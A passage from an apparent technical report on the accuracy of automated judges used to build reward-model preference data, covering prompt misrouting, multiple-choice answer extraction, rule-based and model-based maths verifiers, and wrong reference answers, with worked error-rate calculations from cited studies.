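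*One Model, Two Modes* has some protection against the reverse mistake, where a dangerous prompt goes to the judge for harmless ones. That judge still rates the harmlessness of the response first, ahead of whether it refuses and how helpful it is, so a harmful answer would lose points, though a refusal would too.

### What misrouting costs

Misrouting means sending a prompt to the wrong judge. Its effect on label accuracy is easy to estimate if the misrouted prompts are otherwise typical. Li and colleagues measured 82.21% accuracy for multiple-choice pairs on their own route and 48.13% with the general judge. If a share m of the prompts falls to the general judge, the expected accuracy is

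(1 − m) × 82.21% + m × 48.13%

Misrouting 5% of prompts would reduce accuracy from 82.2% to 80.5%, and misrouting 20% would reduce it to 75.4%. Each percentage point of misrouting lowers accuracy by about a third of a point. The gap between the judges is smaller for mathematics, where misrouting 5% of prompts would reduce accuracy from 80.0% to 78.8%.

The true loss at Tencent could be slightly larger, because the two judges produce different numbers of labels. In the earlier example of four correct and five wrong responses, the multiple-choice route labels at most 26 of the 36 pairs, but the general judge could label all 36. At those rates, 5% of the prompts would supply 6.8% of the labels, and accuracy would be 79.9%. The loss could also be smaller, because a router is most likely to misclassify unusual prompts, and the correct judge might have done badly on those too.

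Misrouting does less harm when the general judge is good, and with the best current judges the gap would be much smaller than 34 points. In *DACE*, however, a wrong safety label reverses the verdict. If a judge is right 95% of the time and 5% of the stored labels are wrong, only 5% of the verdicts on the mislabelled prompts would be right, and overall accuracy would fall by 4.5 points to 90.5%.

Some misrouted prompts never affect training because filters remove them. If an open question goes to a program that looks for one exact answer, every response will probably fail. StepFun tries each prompt 24 times before answer-based training and drops those that always fail or always pass. *Sports Agent* discards groups of responses with nearly identical scores during training. These filters would not remove a multiple-choice question that reached the general judge, because that judge would give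 the responses a range of plausible scores.

Developers publish very little about how often their routers err. *Qwen3 Technical Report* names the model that tagged each question's subject but gives no accuracy for it, and agreement across StepFun's four passes measures consistency rather than accuracy. The closest published results compare judges across a whole type of prompt. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, a model-based verifier for science and mathematics prompts gave results that were 2.0% better on average than those from a standard rule-based checker after 450 training steps. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) includes training runs in which prompts with checkable answers go to a reward model instead of a verifier. These experiments test which judge works better for a type of prompt, but they can't show how often a router sends a prompt to the wrong judge.

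Measuring the router's error rate would take fairly little work. People could assign types to a random sample of 500 prompts and compare their answers with the router's. If the true error rate were 5%, the estimate would usually fall within two percentage points of it. Deciding whether a prompt is multiple choice takes much less time than deciding which of two long responses is better, though annotators would still need a rule for prompts that fit two types.

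## How does the multiple-choice route work, and how often does it err?

On the multiple-choice route, a language model extracts the chosen letter from each response. A program compares that letter with the stored answer, and a judge ranks the responses that are correct. Most of the labels therefore depend on extracting the letter accurately. In published tests, extraction methods have ranged from almost perfect to misreading a third or more of the responses.

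### From nine responses to 36 pairs

Li and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo to extract the chosen option letter from each response. They asked it whether the response directly gave an option and, if so, which one, and told it not to explain. A program sorted the responses into right and wrong sets by comparing strings. gpt-3.5-turbo then compared the responses in the right set with one another, checking whether the reasoning behind each choice was true and relevant to the question.

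For two responses i and j, the label is

- 1 if i is right and j is wrong, or if both are right and the judge scores i higher;
- −1 if j is right and i is wrong, or if both are right and the judge scores j higher;
- 0 if both are wrong.

A label of 1 means i wins, −1 means j wins, and 0 means a tie. Tied pairs add nothing to the reward model's penalty in training. Li and colleagues labelled two wrong responses a tie because they doubted that the judge could rank them sensibly.

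In the earlier question about which gas plants use in photosynthesis, the stored answer is B, carbon dioxide. If four of the nine responses choose B and five choose another letter, comparing letters settles the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs that contain one right and one wrong response. The judge ranks the 6 pairs of right responses, and the 10 pairs of wrong responses are ties. How the pairs split among these three groups depends heavily on how hard the question is.

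| Right responses out of nine | Pairs settled by the letters | Pairs settled by the judge | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

On an easy question, the stored answer has little effect on the labels, which depend almost entirely on the judge. The route produces no labels for a question that every response gets wrong.

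Li and colleagues may not have trained the reward model on all 36 pairs together, because they could fit only five responses per prompt, or 10 pairs, into a graphics processor's memory. Five responses picked at random from the example would give, on average, about 5.6 pairs settled by the answer letters, 1.7 settled by the judge and 2.8 ties.

### What one misread letter does

Suppose the extractor misreads one of the four right responses as wrong. The mistake can affect all eight pairs that include that response. The response now loses to the three other right ones, however good its reasoning is, and ties with the five wrong ones it should have beaten, so the number of labels falls from 26 to 21. No label places a wrong answer above a right one, and some of the three losses may be correct, since the judge might have ranked the response lower anyway.

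The opposite mistake, where the extractor misreads a wrong response as right, also affects eight pairs but is more dangerous. The misread response beats the four other wrong ones, and the judge compares it with the four right ones. It could win those comparisons on detail, like the $40 answer to the haircut problem.

A developer can limit the damage from unreadable responses by treating them as missing instead of wrong. All eight pairs then drop out, so a good response with an unusual layout isn't ranked below any other. But a response that avoids the question also goes unpenalized. Li and colleagues sort responses only into a right set and a wrong set, so a response with no readable letter presumably counts as wrong.

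The published accuracy for this route, 82.21%, covers the judge's rankings as well as the labels based on extracted letters, so it doesn't show how often extraction failed. In the example, 20 of the 26 labels come from the letters and 6 from the judge. If every prompt had that split and the judge did no better than guessing, the letter-based labels would have to be right about 92% of the time to give the published figure, or about 83% of the time if the judge did as well as it did on open questions.

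### Patterns, prompted models and trained extractors

Finding the letter takes the least compute with a regular expression, a text pattern that a program searches for, such as "answer:" followed by one letter. A pattern that takes the first letter after the word "answer" will find B in "Answer: B", but in "The answer is B" it will take the "i" of "is" unless the programmer also required the letter to stand alone.

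A developer can instead prompt a general language model to report the letter, as Li and colleagues did, or train a small model to do this. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared all three methods in *xFinder*. They trained 19 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 responses. Each model received the question, the response and the list of allowed answers, and had to return the chosen answer or report that there was none. The researchers then tested the extractors on question types absent from the training data, checking the results against answers that people had extracted by hand. These are the results for lettered options.

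| Method | Extracted the correct answer | Marked the response correctly as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval's patterns | 59.5% | 78.4% |
| LM Eval Harness's patterns | 65.9% | 81.2% |
| OpenCompass's patterns | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 90.2% (marking directly) |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 97.5% |

UltraEval, LM Eval Harness and OpenCompass are widely used programs for testing language models. The right-hand column is higher because some extraction errors are harmless. If the stored answer is B and the response chose C, an extractor that reports D has misread the response, but still correctly places it in the set of wrong answers. GPT-4's two figures come from separate tasks. For the higher one, it received the stored answer and judged the response without first extracting a letter.

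The right-hand column matters more for preference labels, but a label needs two correct marks. If the error rate is the same for right and wrong responses, OpenCompass would mark both responses in a right-and-wrong pair correctly 76% of the time, and the smaller xFinder model would do so 96% of the time. OpenCompass would get both marks wrong, reversing the label, in only about 1.6% of pairs. It would get one mark wrong in the other 22%, and those pairs would become ties or go to the judge.

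The comparison probably overstates xFinder's advantage somewhat. The xFinder models had learned the researchers' conventions, such as when to report that a response has no valid answer, from thousands of examples, whereas GPT-4 had only an instruction. GPT-4 had also produced the first version of the training labels, and people corrected the cases where two prompts gave different results. Its 65.8% may therefore reflect the instruction as much as its ability to extract answers. The cost difference is harder to dispute. Extracting answers from 800 responses cost $5.06 with GPT-4 and about $0.02 with the smaller xFinder model.

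A good set of patterns can also beat a prompted model. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) wrote a script to extract answers from the responses of 26 small models and checked 1,809 of its results by hand. The script was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT only 66%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 29% of the responses that both processed. Khatun and Brown had an advantage because they knew these models' quirks.

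The script found no letter in 728 responses, and only 7 of those contained one. It reported a letter in 1,081 responses and was wrong in 86 of them, which can put a wrong response into the set of correct responses. A developer who checks only the responses where the script found no letter would therefore miss most of its errors.

### How accurate extraction is with recent models

Prompted extraction worked much better in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on standard tests and needed to extract answers from about 100,000 responses. Its pipeline combines pattern matching with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For most of the multiple-choice tests, it uses the pattern-matching result only if the model finds no answer.

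One of the researchers reviewed 1,280 results and agreed with 98.7% of them. The 1,280 included 982 from tests with lettered options. In 14 of those, the pipeline either found no answer where there was one or returned a different letter from the one in the response. Ten of the 14 errors were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because its questions can have many more than four options.

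For multiple choice, the reviewer looked only at responses that the pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable. The review is therefore a good test for false rejections, and the result is encouraging. The ten TruthfulQA errors came from roughly 2,000 responses, most of them right, so the pipeline wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of the right answers. But the reviewer never saw wrong responses that the pipeline had misread as right, and those mistakes are more harmful in preference data.

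Simple patterns rarely fail when the answer format is strict enough. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires about attitudes, with firm instructions on how to answer, and used a regular expression to extract the number of the chosen option. They checked 100 outputs from each model and found two errors in the 1,700, both from Llama 3.1 8B.

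A developer can't simply copy that format for preference data, because a response that is only a number gives the judge no reasoning to compare. A reasonable compromise is to ask for an explanation followed by a last line in a fixed format. Yu and colleagues used such prompts for some of their data. LM Eval Harness extracted 85.0% of lettered answers correctly on a test set with these prompts and 65.9% on the set without them, although the questions also differed.

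### Responses that are hard to read

Extraction errors come mostly from a few kinds of response. One kind gives an option's text without its letter, such as "Plants take in carbon dioxide." An extractor needs the list of options to know that this means B. The instruction printed by Li and colleagues includes the response but not the question or the options, so gpt-3.5-turbo would have had to guess or report no choice. Wang and colleagues instruct their extractor to accept an option's text, or a paraphrase of it, as a choice.

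A capable extractor that is shown the question may know the answer and, if the response is vague, could report the correct letter instead of the one the response supports. Leaving out the question makes this less likely, but the extractor may then miss answers given as text rather than as a letter. A developer could check for the problem by storing a deliberately wrong answer for some questions and seeing whether the extractor still reports the answers given in the responses.

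Other responses contain several letters. A person can easily find the answer in "A is wrong because plants release oxygen, so the answer is B", but a pattern that takes the first capital letter standing alone will return A. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns with two safeguards. If the word "answer" appears with a letter several times, the program takes the last one. If letters are marked only by bold or braces, it accepts one only when there are no others. A ranked list such as "C, D, A, B" is more ambiguous, and Wang and colleagues count it as no answer because it doesn't give a single choice.

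Some responses don't choose an option. Khatun and Brown found models that listed every option, sometimes with an argument for each, and never picked one. Models may also refuse or ask the user to clarify the question. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the score, while Peng and colleagues count a refusal as wrong. For preference data, counting a refusal as wrong is sensible if the question is harmless, because the user asked for an answer and didn't get one.

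How often these problems arise depends on the model and the prompt. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, Peng and colleagues counted 1,119 responses from MiniMax-M1 that broke the required format, but 5 from GPT-5. Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash broke it 707 times with an ordinary prompt and 26 times when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The researchers scored every response twice, once marking any response with a format error wrong and once searching for the answer in other formats, and used the more lenient scores in their analysis.

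Uneven errors like these can bias preference data when the responses come from several models, as Tencent's did. If one model tends to write its answers in a form the extractor misses, its correct responses will keep losing to other correct ones, and the reward model may learn to score its style lower. Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect in model rankings. On one set of common-sense questions, the small model InternLM2-1.8B-Chat ranked first of ten with UltraEval's patterns and fifth with OpenCompass's.

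### Lucky guesses

A perfect extractor would still accept a lucky guess. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets another 10% right by chance. Its score is 70%, and one in seven of its right answers, about 14%, is a guess. For a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses among n options, the share of right answers that are guesses is

((1 − k) / n) / (k + (1 − k) / n)

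Partial knowledge raises the share of right answers that are guesses. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, its guesses are right half the time, and that share is 25%.

The guesses are concentrated in the hardest questions. Suppose all nine responses to a question pick one of the four letters at random. At least one will be right 92% of the time, and on average 13.5 of the 36 pairs will have one right and one wrong answer, and so receive a label. These labels correctly record which response has the right letter, so a check of label accuracy might find nothing wrong. But the winners and losers differ only by luck, so the reward model can't learn anything useful about reasoning from them.

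The judge's check of the reasoning catches only part of this. In the example with four right responses, suppose one is a guess. A perfect judge would rank it below the other three, but it would still beat all five wrong responses, because the judge does not compare right responses with wrong ones. If the guess is the only right response, the judge has nothing to compare it with and does not check its reasoning. A response that gives only a letter has no reasoning to check, though the judge may well rank it low for that.

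A model can also reason towards the right option and then give the wrong letter, as Gemma 3 12B did on a science question shown in *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026). The multiple-choice route would group that response with the incorrect ones, so it would lose to a lucky guess. Having the judge compare the reasoning in every pair might correct such cases, but the judge would again decide pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and it had labelled multiple-choice questions no better than chance.

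### The order of the options

A guess can also be right more than one time in four if the position of the right answer is predictable. Khatun and Brown found that 13 of their 26 small models chose A almost every time, and that 11 of those 13 still did after the options were shuffled. Such a model would be right on almost every question whose stored answer is A, without understanding any of them.

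Larger models can use subtler clues. Nowak and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" answer, so a model should score about 25%. But each prompt began with five solved examples, and the researchers moved the correct answers in the examples along with those in the questions. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS referred to the answers in the examples when explaining its choice.

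Prompts in preference data usually don't contain solved examples, so this trick would seldom work there. But if B is the stored answer more often than the other letters, reinforcement learning could reward a policy model for favouring B when it is unsure. Shuffling each question's options before training prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

Even when extraction is perfect, the order of the answer options can change a model's answer. When Jung and colleagues reversed the options on a questionnaire about sexism, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time. Changing the colon after "Your answer" to a question mark left 98% of its answers the same, so randomness doesn't explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers after either change, so reversing the order probably had little effect on it beyond ordinary variation. These were attitude questions, which have no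 right answers, and a model may well be steadier on questions of fact.

A developer can also use shuffling to detect guesses, by asking each question twice with the right answer under a different letter and accepting the responses only if both are right. A model that always chooses A would never pass. The model that knows 60% of the answers would guess correctly twice on only 2.5% of the questions, and guesses would fall from 14% of its accepted answers to 4%. Asking twice doubles the number of responses to generate.

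### Removing the letters or the options

Nowak and colleagues suggest keeping the options but removing the letters. Each option begins with a dash, and the model writes out its full answer. A small embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, then finds the option most similar to that answer. On five standard tests with 13 models, this cut the variation caused by changing the right answer's position to about a third of its previous level, with a small loss of accuracy and about 3% more computing time. Several models also fell close to 25% on the random-word questions.

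The method always selects the most similar option, so in preference labelling it would assign a choice even to a refusal. To prevent this, a developer would have to set a minimum similarity, below which the response counts as having no answer. Options that differ by a single word, such as "increases" and "decreases", could also be hard to tell apart by similarity alone.

A further step is to remove the options altogether. "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" works just as well as an open question, and a model that doesn't know the answer is far less likely to guess it. Nowak and colleagues note that this doesn't suit questions that have no single unambiguous answer without the options. "Which of these is a mammal?" makes no sense without the list, and "What is a common cause of headaches?" has many good answers, but the dataset stores only one. Where the conversion does work,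 the judge must decide whether the response means the same as the stored answer instead of extracting a letter.

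## How does grading against a reference answer work in mathematics, and how often does it err?

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer but many ways of writing it, so the judge has to decide whether the answer in a response means the same as the reference answer. Li and colleagues gave this job to a prompted language model. Most later pipelines use a rule-based checker, a model-based verifier, or a checker backed by a verifier. In ordinary mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject about one right answer in ten. Model-based verifiers can do much better or much worse, depending on the model.

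### Scoring two responses at once

For each pair of responses, Li and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo the question, the reference answer and both responses in one prompt. The judge compared each final result with the reference answer and gave each response a base score from 1 to 10. It then looked for errors in the working and deducted 3 points if it found any. The response with the higher final score won.

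On the multiple-choice route, a program first sorts the responses into right and wrong, so every right response ranks above every wrong one. The mathematics prompt combines sorting and ranking in one step and sets no base score for right or wrong answers, so it doesn't guarantee that order.

Suppose one response to the haircut problem reaches $28.75 but writes the tip as $3.57 in its working. It might get a base score of 10 and lose 3 points for the error, leaving it with 7. Another response correctly works out the tip of $3.75 and stops there, giving the wrong final answer. It loses no points because its steps are correct, and a lenient judge could give it 8 for getting most of the way. The wrong answer would then win by 8 to 7. A right answer with an error in its working beats a wrong answer with no deduction only if its base score is more than 3 points higher.

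A small change to the prompt would restore the guarantee. If every right answer started at 10 and no wrong answer could start above 6, the lowest possible score for a right answer would be 7.

The prompt also has no rule for two wrong responses. The paper's general description treats them as tied, but with this prompt the judge returns only two scores, which don't show whether either answer was right. One of two wrong answers, such as $3.75 and $40, may therefore have been labelled the winner.

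Another drawback is that each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so the judge could treat the same response as right in one pair and wrong in another. Checking each response once against the reference takes only nine verdicts and can't produce this kind of contradiction.

### How a rule-based checker works

A typical rule-based checker has four steps. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the response ends with 0.5.

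1. The program extracts the final answer. Many prompts tell the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The program then looks for the box.
2. It normalises the text by removing differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or a full stop at the end.
3. It parses what is left, which means turning the text into a number or formula that it can calculate with. "0.5" becomes a decimal, and "1/2" becomes one divided by two.
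4. It compares the two answers. Many checkers accept identical text immediately. If the text differs, they test whether the two numbers are close enough, and then whether algebra can turn one formula into the other.

Some checkers skip steps. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The checker supplied with Verl, a program for reinforcement learning, mainly matches text. The checkers from Alibaba's Qwen team and from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can also parse LaTeX.

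The first step, extracting the answer, can matter as much as the last. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

These pairs show what a checker has to handle:

| Reference answer | Answer in the response | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Converting both to numbers |
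| 2 < x < 5 | (2, 5) | Reading the brackets as an interval |
| π/4 | 45° | Converting radians to degrees |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Converting units |
| −4ni | −4in | Ignoring the order of multiplication |
| The number of ways to choose 4 things from n | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Expanding the standard formula |

Huang and colleagues found a checker that rejected both the angle and the formula for choosing four things. The −4ni example comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a Meta paper by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026). The checker in that paper also had trouble with the letter i, which stands for the square root of −1, because the reference used an upright i and the response used an italic one.

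A programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, but whether some answers match depends on the question. For example, (2, 5) is the same as 2 < x < 5 if the question asks for a range of values, but not if it asks for a point on a graph. A checker that receives only the two answers can't determine which meaning applies.

Looser rules can also cause false acceptances. A checker that deletes units will accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". One that allows small rounding errors may accept a wrong whole number. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, traced the off-by-one errors of the checker mentioned earlier to a tolerance of 0.01%, which allows 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Requiring an exact match for whole numbers would fix this.

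### How often rule-based checkers err

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and had several models answer them. GPT-4o then labelled whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels, including 200 from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa 0.93).

The results are given as precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. A recall of 0.93 means the checker rejects 7% of right answers. The table shows recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model tested.

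| Checker | Four mathematics datasets, average | Hardest of the four (Skywork-OR1) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so the checkers' main error was rejecting correct answers, especially in science, where answers are more varied and less structured. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solved harder problems whose answers were more complicated to write down.

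A checker with high precision can still accept more than a few of the wrong answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a checker has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.988, close to Hugging Face's results on Skywork-OR1. It would accept 704 right answers and about 9 wrong ones. Those 9 would be only 1.2% of the accepted answers but about 4% of the 200 wrong ones.

In the *TinyV* study, 38.5% of the responses that the checker rejected were correct (87,000 of 226,000). The abstract instead puts these false negatives at over 38% of the responses that a model generated. Two language models re-marked the rejected responses, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. A manual review of 200 that passed found one mistake. Requiring both models to agree probably makes the count slightly too low.

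A rough calculation makes this figure comparable with the others. The researchers generated about a million responses, four to each of more than 250,000 problems. If the checker was right to accept all the responses outside the 226,000, there were about 861,000 right answers, and it rejected 10% of them. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because responses without a boxed answer also fell outside the 226,000.

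The most common causes of error were differences in language, formatting and notation. Language differences arise when the reference or the response contains ordinary words as well as mathematics. The error rate varied by source, and more than half of the rejected responses to one set of Chinese school problems were correct.

False rejections can be much more common on problems chosen for their difficulty. Another *TinyV* experiment used 5,000 problems on which few earlier responses had passed. During training, about 20% of all responses to them were right answers that the checker rejected. A problem can have a low pass rate because it is hard to solve or because its answer is hard to check, so choosing problems this way may concentrate the checker's errors.

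These errors tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. If a checker can't read the reference answer, it may reject every correct response to that problem. The pipeline then produces no labels for the problem, which wastes it but doesn't train the reward model on false labels. An isolated false rejection does more damage, because the response is then labelled worse than other correct ones.

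### Model-based verifiers

A model-based verifier receives the reference answer, the response's final answer and sometimes the question. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o, which they used for labelling, that it need not solve the problem itself, which makes the task much easier than general judging. In one example, a small model converted 45° into π/4 radians and correctly accepted an answer that a rule-based checker had rejected.

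Verifiers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If errors on the two responses are independent, these rates give the following results for a pair with one right and one wrong response.

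| Result | Rule-based checker | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The right response wins | 89.6% | 55.6% |
| Both pass | 0% | 28.2% |
| Both fail | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| The wrong response wins | 0% | 5.4% |

The verifier would reverse about 9% of the labels it produced. Pairs in which both responses pass are another risk, because a general judge might choose between them on style.

Gupta and Joshi don't name the verifier in that comparison. They also cite a reward model with a very different pattern of errors, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A developer therefore can't assume that all model-based verifiers err in the same direction.

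Huang and colleagues found that some model-based verifiers accept even an empty answer under certain conditions. They found this weakness mainly in verifiers that generate text, and much less in those trained to return only a verdict.

### Sending only the rejections to a model

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, so many developers keep every acceptance and send only the rejections to a model. This combination, called a hybrid verifier, takes less compute than sending every answer to the model, and the model can't introduce errors in the easy cases that the checker already handles well.

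In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the checker rejected 96 right answers and 191 wrong ones. If a model then rechecked these and accepted 60% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it would recover about 58 right answers and let in about 10 more wrong ones. The false rejection rate would fall from 12% to about 5%, but the false acceptance rate would roughly double, from about 4.5% to 9.5%. A hybrid can never reduce false acceptances, because nothing rechecks the answers the checker accepted.

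The results on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, depend heavily on the model. Huang and colleagues tested each verifier both alone and behind the Hugging Face checker, which had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877 on its own.

| Verifier | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision in hybrid | Recall in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.948 | 0.721 | 0.954 | 0.903 |
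| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.979 | 0.880 | 0.971 | 0.904 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.989 | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| general-verifier | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The small DeepSeek model did worse than the checker on its own, partly because it overthought simple comparisons. The hybrid avoids this by not sending it the simple cases. The last two verifiers, trained specifically to grade answers, did best.

The paper's text gives the hybrid's precision as above 98%. With the small DeepSeek model, which the researchers used in their main training run, this is true on three of the datasets, but precision on Skywork-OR1 was 95.4%. The drop looks modest because most of the answers the hybrid accepted had already passed the checker. When the small model was tested only on answers the checker had rejected, just 52% of those it accepted were right. Developers should therefore test a verifier on the checker's rejections,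 since those are the only answers it will grade.

*TinyV* is itself a hybrid. Its verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 159,000 answers, half of them right and half wrong. It returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning and adds only about 6% overhead to training. But Gupta and Joshi point out that its false acceptance rate, which is the rate a hybrid is most likely to make worse, is unreported.

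### Equations, matrices and other complicated answers

Most mathematics datasets favour short answers, partly because they are easy to check. Aggarwal and colleagues instead studied answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions (which use different formulas over different ranges). Many of these answers come from graduate-level problems.

To compare verifiers, the researchers collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3. Math-Verify had accepted half of these answers, and o3 had accepted the other half. Two people then judged each answer. On the 168 answers where both people gave the same verdict, they agreed with o3 in 94.05% of cases and with Math-Verify in 5.95%.

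These percentages show which of the two to believe when they disagree. They aren't general error rates, because the researchers left out every answer on which the two agreed, which would include most of the easy ones. The percentages have to add up to 100% because exactly one of the two was right in every remaining case.

The reported precision and recall make it possible to work out the number of each kind of error.

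| Verifier | False rejections, out of 75 right answers | False acceptances, out of 93 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 70 | 88 |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion parameters | 26 | 5 |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 2 |

The 88 false acceptances are surprising, because rule-based checkers rarely accepted wrong answers in the other studies. They show that a rule-based checker can accept wrong answers when the answers are complicated. We can't tell from them how common the error is, because the researchers deliberately looked for 100 cases in which only Math-Verify accepted the answer. The cause is also unclear, since the paper's examples of Math-Verify's mistakes are all false rejections. A hybrid would keep all 88 errors, so for answers like these it may be better to have a strong model check everything.

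General-purpose models did better here than models trained to grade. Even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for general-verifier, the best verifier on Skywork-OR1. The difference may come from the more complicated answers, and the general-purpose models in this test were also newer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 2 of the 93 wrong answers, a much smaller share than the verifier accepted in the MATH-500 comparison, though the two tests used different responses.

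*Step 3.5 Flash* also supports using a model to check answers. Training with a model-based verifier beat training with a standard checker by 2.0% on average. This comparison measured the trained model's performance, so it doesn't show which kinds of verdict improved.

### Consistent programs with conflicting settings

A rule-based checker repeats its own verdicts, but different checkers, and even different settings of one checker, often disagree.

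Xin measured how often checkers wrongly reject answers equivalent to the reference, without needing anyone to label responses. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that kept their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or changing how a fraction was written. A checker that rejects such a rewrite must be wrong. These are the results for four configurations.

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict |
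|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 100% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Text matching after normalising | 95.2% | 100% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites. The plain-expression setting rejected only 46.2% of them, so it probably also accepted some that the default setting rejected.

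The configuration that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then algebraically accepted every rewritten correct answer for which it returned a verdict. Its only errors were crashes, time-outs and answers it couldn't parse. A pipeline that treats a missing verdict as a failure would still mark those correct answers wrong.

The simplest method accepted the most rewrites, largely because of the kinds of rewrite in the test. Half of the rewrites tested with the default Math-Verify setting changed only spacing or punctuation, and these caused 93.0% of its errors. Cleaning up spacing and punctuation first could raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. But text matching rejected 35.1% of rewrites involving square roots, while the default Math-Verify setting rejected 0.2%.

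The four configurations didn't all receive the same rewrites, because Xin excluded types that a checker wasn't designed to handle. She had also created 2,000 of the reference answers herself to cover rarer forms. Without those answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and text matching fell slightly behind the configuration that also uses numbers and algebra. Models don't write these variants equally often, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many real responses a checker would reject. They do show that a developer needs to record the software's version and settings, as well as its name, to identify the judge.

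Model-based verifiers can contradict themselves in another way. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers to the same problem with one another. Sometimes it judged one answer equal to a second and the second equal to a third, but the first different from the third, so at least one verdict had to be wrong. The researchers used the other answers to decide which verdicts to keep. This made the verdicts consistent but couldn't guarantee that they were right.

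### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect checker will produce wrong labels. Suppose a problem has nine responses: four are right, two make the same mistake as the reference, and three are wrong in other ways. The checker passes the two that match the reference and fails the other seven. Pairing each pass with each fail gives 14 preference labels. Eight of them rank a wrong answer above a right one, and the other six rank one wrong answer above another.

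If no response makes the same mistake as the reference, all nine fail and there are no labels. A wrong reference is therefore most harmful when it repeats a common mistake, which is more likely if a language model wrote the reference.

Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to write both the problems and the reference answers for their training set. The model answered each problem eight times, and the researchers kept the most common answer if at least five of the eight agreed. After this and other filters, 248,748 of 382,920 problems remained. Requiring agreement removes many careless errors, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. The model also decided which answers agreed, so errors in either its answers or its comparisons could affect the reference.

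Reliable figures for wrong references in mathematics are scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right. These had been rejected either because the reference was incomplete or because the comparison had failed. The figure combines both problems, but a better verifier can fix only the failed comparisons, and somebody has to correct the incomplete references.

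A developer could look for likely errors in the reference answers by having several strong models answer each problem. If the models agree with one another but not with the reference, a person should check the reference. This would have little value if one of those models had written the reference, because that model might repeat its own mistake.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A student can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the right answer by an invalid method. A rule-based checker would accept this response, as would a model-based verifier that receives only the final answer, because neither checks the working. If correct answers are always ranked above incorrect ones, this response would even rank above one with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line.

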